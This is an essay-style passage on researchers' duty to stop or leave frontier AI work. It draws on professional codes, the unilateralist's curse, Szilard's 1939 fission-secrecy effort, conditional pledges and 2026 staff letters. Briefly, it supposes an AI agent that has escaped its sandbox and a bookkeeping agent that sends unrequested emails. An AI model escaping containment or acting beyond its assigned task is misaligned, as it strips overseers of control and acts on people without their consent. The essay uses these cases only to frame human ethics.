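Suppose an agent has escaped its sandbox and only the engineer on duty knows how to shut it down. Even if she decided that morning to resign, she should shut it down before she leaves. A duty to stop can therefore give way when leaving makes harm more likely. It is harder to say whether it also gives way when someone merely expects their replacement to be worse.

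Williams's examples involve what he calls a reliable choice, in which it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to the worse outcome. He also accepts that the more horrible the act, the more probable its good result has to be. Jim has the captain and his captives in front of him, while a researcher who trains frontier models has to guess how much harm an applicant she has never met would do in her place. That may be only slightly more than she would do herself. If she thinks the replacement would do 10% more harm, any w above 1.1 is enough for her to leave. But Williams also calls it a cop-out to pretend that reliable choices never occur, and a few people in AI may well face one.

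If expecting a worse replacement were always enough to justify staying, hardly anyone would ever have a duty to stop. A thousand researchers could fully staff a project they all thought was wrong, each believing that whoever replaced them would be less careful. Rotblat's reason for staying depended on whether Germany was building a bomb, so he could tell when it no longer applied, but a worse applicant may be available for as long as the job exists.

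On Kutz's account, a researcher can be complicit even when she is right to stay. Someone who keeps a job training models so that a reckless rival won't get it is still helping to build them, and would have to account for her part if they did great harm.

### What professional codes require

Professional codes deal mainly with reporting danger. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, adopted its current code in 2018. Members must report any signs of system risks that might result in harm. If their leaders don't act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but members should first assess the situation carefully, because misguided reports can also do harm. The duty is broader than in the 1992 code, which covered only dangers that might cause serious personal or social damage.

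*New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (Xconomy, 2018) quotes the passage on machine learning in which ACM comes closest to requiring a stop. ACM says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. Neither option requires a company to end the research.

ACM enforces its code mildly. Anyone may submit a complaint against a member, but ACM can't discipline nonmembers. Don Gotterbarn, who led the code's revision, told Xconomy that ACM had occasionally disciplined or expelled members under the old code and now mainly wanted to talk through problems with people and companies.

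Engineers' codes are somewhat stricter. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if their judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life or property. They must also withdraw from the project if a client insists on plans that break engineering standards. This duty to stop depends on accepted standards, and frontier AI has few. In Britain, the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) overhauled its code in April, partly because of AI.

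Scientists' codes of conduct may offer even less guidance. In 2014, Physics World reported on a talk by Smithson, who had met people trying to make smallpox more lethal. She wondered whether scientists shouldn't sometimes "just say no", and complained that most scientific bodies' codes deal only with plagiarism and fraud.

A duty to report is useful when the people in charge don't know about a danger, or when someone outside would stop them if told about it. It wouldn't help George, because the laboratory's managers already know that chemical weapons kill people. Jonas could meet ACM's requirements and still go back to building the agent. He would only have to tell the board about the unrequested emails and, if the board ignored him, warn the customers.

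## When one researcher's judgement should decide

Jonas could be wrong about the bookkeeping agent. If he resigns and is wrong, he loses a good job and the company hires someone else. If he deletes the code before leaving, everyone loses the product, including colleagues who read the same logs and disagreed with him. How far he should trust his own judgement depends partly on how much others would lose if he acted on it and was wrong.

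### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five researchers each know how to carry out a project that would do more harm than good. All five mean well and think independently, but each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile, and any of them can go ahead without the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A researcher working alone would make this mistake only 20% of the time. With ten researchers, the chance rises to 89%.

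Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Here, whoever most overestimates the project's value decides for everyone. Ordinary errors are enough to cause this, even if nobody is selfish or biased. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. A landowner named Thomas Austin thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

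The same problem arises when any of the five can halt a good project. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that somebody halts it is also 67%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

The two mistakes are equally likely in this example, but they may not be equally harmful. People can't undo a release of rabbits, whereas they can usually restart a project halted by mistake, even if they lose time and sometimes the opportunity. For autonomous recursive self-improvement, the more worrying version is therefore the one where several companies could start and the most optimistic of them does.

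### Acts that decide for other people

The unilateralist's curse arises only when one person's act settles the matter for others. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might set off an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind and told colleagues, which Bostrom and colleagues credit with triggering Britain's atomic bomb project. Other physicists could have released the same information, so any one of them could have ended the secrecy for all. Rotblat's decision to leave Los Alamos in 1944 did not bind anyone else. The work went on, and if leaving was a mistake, the project lost only one physicist.

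A researcher's resignation usually doesn't stop a project, just as Joseph Rotblat's departure didn't stop the Manhattan Project. The easier she is to replace, the less she can impose her mistakes on others by resigning. So it is inconsistent to tell her both that quitting will change nothing and that she has no right to decide for everyone. But if a training run can't continue without her, walking out halfway through amounts to a veto.

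Destroying work is much harder to defend. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees can delete a valuable model, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding to. The chance that somebody deletes it is 63%.

When several researchers could each leak something, the one who most overestimates the benefit is the most likely to do it. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, is a strong reason against publishing a model's weights, because publication is irreversible and affects everyone. It is only a weak objection to reporting a hidden danger to a regulator, since that passes the decision to someone with the authority to make it. A public call for a halt also leaves the decision to others.

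A veto can also be part of someone's job. A company might let a safety officer block releases, and she does nothing improper by using that power. But if five officers each have a veto, and each independently has a 20% chance of misjudging a good release, they will block about two thirds of the good ones.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer starts or halts projects too often. They describe several ways to do this.

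The simplest approach is for researchers to discuss their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but they can still disagree after hearing everything. Sometimes they can't have that discussion, because sharing the information is the act in dispute.

A researcher who can't consult the others can adjust her own threshold for acting. Before going ahead with a project, she asks how much it would be worth if her estimate were the highest in the group, since that is when her decision matters most. If she is thinking of halting it, she assumes that hers is the lowest. In the paper's model, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, someone in a group of two should act only if her estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, where the standard deviation is that of people's errors. In a group of four, the threshold is 1. In the example with five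 researchers, each would have to reduce her chance of wrongly approving the project from 20% to about 4.4% to bring the group's chance back down to 20%.

Finally, people can defer to the group while keeping their own opinion, or "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote. A vote would go wrong only if at least three of the five researchers were mistaken, and the probability of that is about 6%. If a vote is impossible, each can try to predict how it would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut the chance of a mistake from 67% to 20%, because only one person's error would count. The biologists who put off their experiments until they could decide together at the Asilomar conference in 1975 followed this version of the principle.

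It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people never acquired the means to carry out a project because they thought it was a bad idea, so leaving them out skews the result. A vote among staff at frontier AI companies would leave out Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, who resigned, and everyone who never applied because they thought the work was wrong.

### When the majority is wrong

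The main objection is that dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought nobody should. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also discussed Galileo and admitted that it was embarrassing for the principle to imply that he should have obeyed the Church. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, adds the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It argues that dissenters already face enough pressure, from lost funding to prison, without a general rule of conformity adding to it.

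The philosophers reply that successful dissenters may simply be easier to remember than the failures. People in the past may also have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. But the philosophers accept that removing the curse could make things worse where people are still this deferential. The 2013 version also raises the problem that conformity helps powerful groups hold together. When several mafia bosses run a cartel, everyone else is better off if each boss leaves as soon as he wants to.

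Employees of a frontier AI company are also unrepresentative of humanity, because they chose to work there and many own shares in the company. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, which gives their staff a common reason to continue the research.

Suppose such incentives raise each of the five researchers' chances of wrongly approving a harmful project from 20% to 60%. A majority vote would then approve it 68% of the time, so one unbiased outsider, who would be wrong 20% of the time, would do much better. If any of the five can halt the project, however, it goes ahead only when all five are wrong, which happens 8% of the time. They will also halt some good projects. If each wrongly rejects a good project 5% of the time, together they will halt about 23% of the good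 ones. That loss is reasonable when the harm would be irreversible, but high when the project is a bookkeeping agent.

A commenter on the forum post advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", and argues that agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who don't usually think alike. If most employees take their views on risk from the same few leaders, agreement among a thousand of them is weak evidence that they are right.

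Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument for conformity but thinks that existing institutions often take care of the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials will look for those effects. The curse matters most where society has no such protection. Armstrong's three cases are small risks of extreme disaster, poorly regulated areas, and new technologies, and he wrote that future AI would involve all three.

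Armstrong also observes that flu researchers who made viruses more dangerous defended their field when challenged, and relied on reviewers with similar priorities. If he is right, the curse can be most serious where colleagues' opinions are least reliable. An AI researcher should then consult a wider group, including outside evaluators, regulators and people who will be affected but have no financial stake, rather than trust only herself.

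### Szilard and the fission papers

In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to get his whole field to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. Scientists had just discovered that a neutron can split a uranium atom, and if each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down the chance of a chain reaction, which he considered remote, while Szilard, in recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, said that the conservative thing was to assume it would happen.

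On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was doing similar experiments. He said he would cable if the Americans decided to withhold their results. He had sent no cable by mid-March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep the result secret. Fermi disagreed, but he said he would accept the majority's wishes and had the journal delay the papers.

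At the end of March, Szilard and his friends proposed a better plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to get credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay publication. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr and a rival group in Washington.

Joliot's group refused. Its members believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They knew of only two people promoting the pact, both refugees, and doubted that everyone would keep to it. They also feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. A mistaken news report also convinced them that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists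 that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Letters between Joliot and Szilard show that Joliot agreed with the principle. He wrote in April that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research. He was right, but his own laboratory was the main one that had not joined. Each group could publish alone, so a single refusal was enough to defeat the plan.

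Restraint worked better in 1940. Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and, against his wishes, kept the result secret. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon for their reactor, and relied instead on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which withheld the sensitive ones and planned to credit their authors later. The war had made physicists more willing to cooperate, but the new system also required less trust, because a few editors could stop a paper that its author wanted to publish.

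### Pledges to stop if others stop

Joliot feared being the only one to hold back. A conditional pledge addresses this fear because its signers promise to stop only once enough others have made the same promise.

Suppose the worried researchers at each of two rival AI companies are deciding whether to stop. A group that stops loses 3 units in pay and career prospects. If both groups stop, the race slows down, which each group values at 8, for a net gain of 5. If only one group stops, it loses 3 and the race continues, while the other group keeps its jobs and gains 2 from having a slower rival.

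| What the first group does | The other group is willing to stop | The other group carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Stops regardless | 5 | −3 |
| Carries on regardless | 2 | 0 |
| Pledges to stop if the other group does | 5 | 0 |

The pledge matches the best alternative in both columns, removing the risk of losing 3 while keeping the chance of gaining 5.

The pledge is less stable if carrying on alone is worth 7 instead of 2, perhaps because the group's shares would rise sharply. Each side then does better by carrying on no matter what the other does, which is known as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in this position. A pledge would still help, because the other group won't stop unless the first one does. But once both had stopped, each would be tempted to start again, so they would need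 a way to check on each other.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, sets out such a pledge for individuals. Signers would stop working on more capable AI for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier company signed, with both numbers still to be chosen. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. A website would show how many had signed at each company, without naming the companies, and would reveal the signers' names only if the pledge took effect.

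The proposal acknowledges several difficulties. The organisers would have to verify where signers work without alerting their employers, and the proposal has no real solution to this. Foreign staff in the United States could lose their visas if they were fired and didn't find a new sponsor within 60 days. Researchers in China might face worse. The list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, so, as in 1939, one absent group could stop the plan from going ahead.

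A conditional pledge mainly solves the problem of a researcher having to stop work alone. It also gives some protection against error, because one mistaken researcher can't trigger it, but how much depends on the threshold. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers wrongly think a halt is needed. If the threshold is 150 rather than 500, they can start a walkout that the other 800 consider a mistake. The threshold should be a share of the staff, since a fixed number is a much larger part of a small company than of a big one.

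No signature threshold can guard against an error that all the signers share. Publishing the totals could make this worse if people sign because others have, since each new signature would then add little evidence. Signers could reduce the problem by writing down their reasons before they see the count.

### What AI staff have signed

Employees of AI companies made several joint statements in 2026. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter asking for limits on military uses of AI. They accused the US government of trying to divide the companies, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. An early count in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the signatures at more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, some of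 them anonymous. In April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked the company to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Another signatory, a Google employee quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic.

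None of the three letters commits its signers to stop working if their request fails. Bengio's appeal in October did ask people to leave, but he didn't make this conditional on how many others would.

Still, such letters can help bring about a pledge, because people won't make a conditional promise if they think nobody else would join. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that he had said "what we've all been saying", The Irish Times reported. Private agreement doesn't always lead to action. *why i left google deepmind* recounts months of asking senior colleagues and other respected people to help stop a military AI deal. Nearly all declined, and the writer left.

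Some employees have begun to organise. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, announced in September, aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes something close to a conditional pledge. If OpenAI told its researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, they could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built one too. If they said yes, both groups could refuse without worrying that the other company would get ahead. The post argues that agreements between workers attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies, though it concedes that this example may be borderline legal.

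Workers who organise may also be harder to dismiss. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October after accusing them of a leak, but the post says the accusations now seem false. American law protects employees who strike over working conditions but not those who strike purely over public safety, who would have to rely on being hard to replace. The post urges workers to act soon, because AI could start taking over their jobs in 2027.
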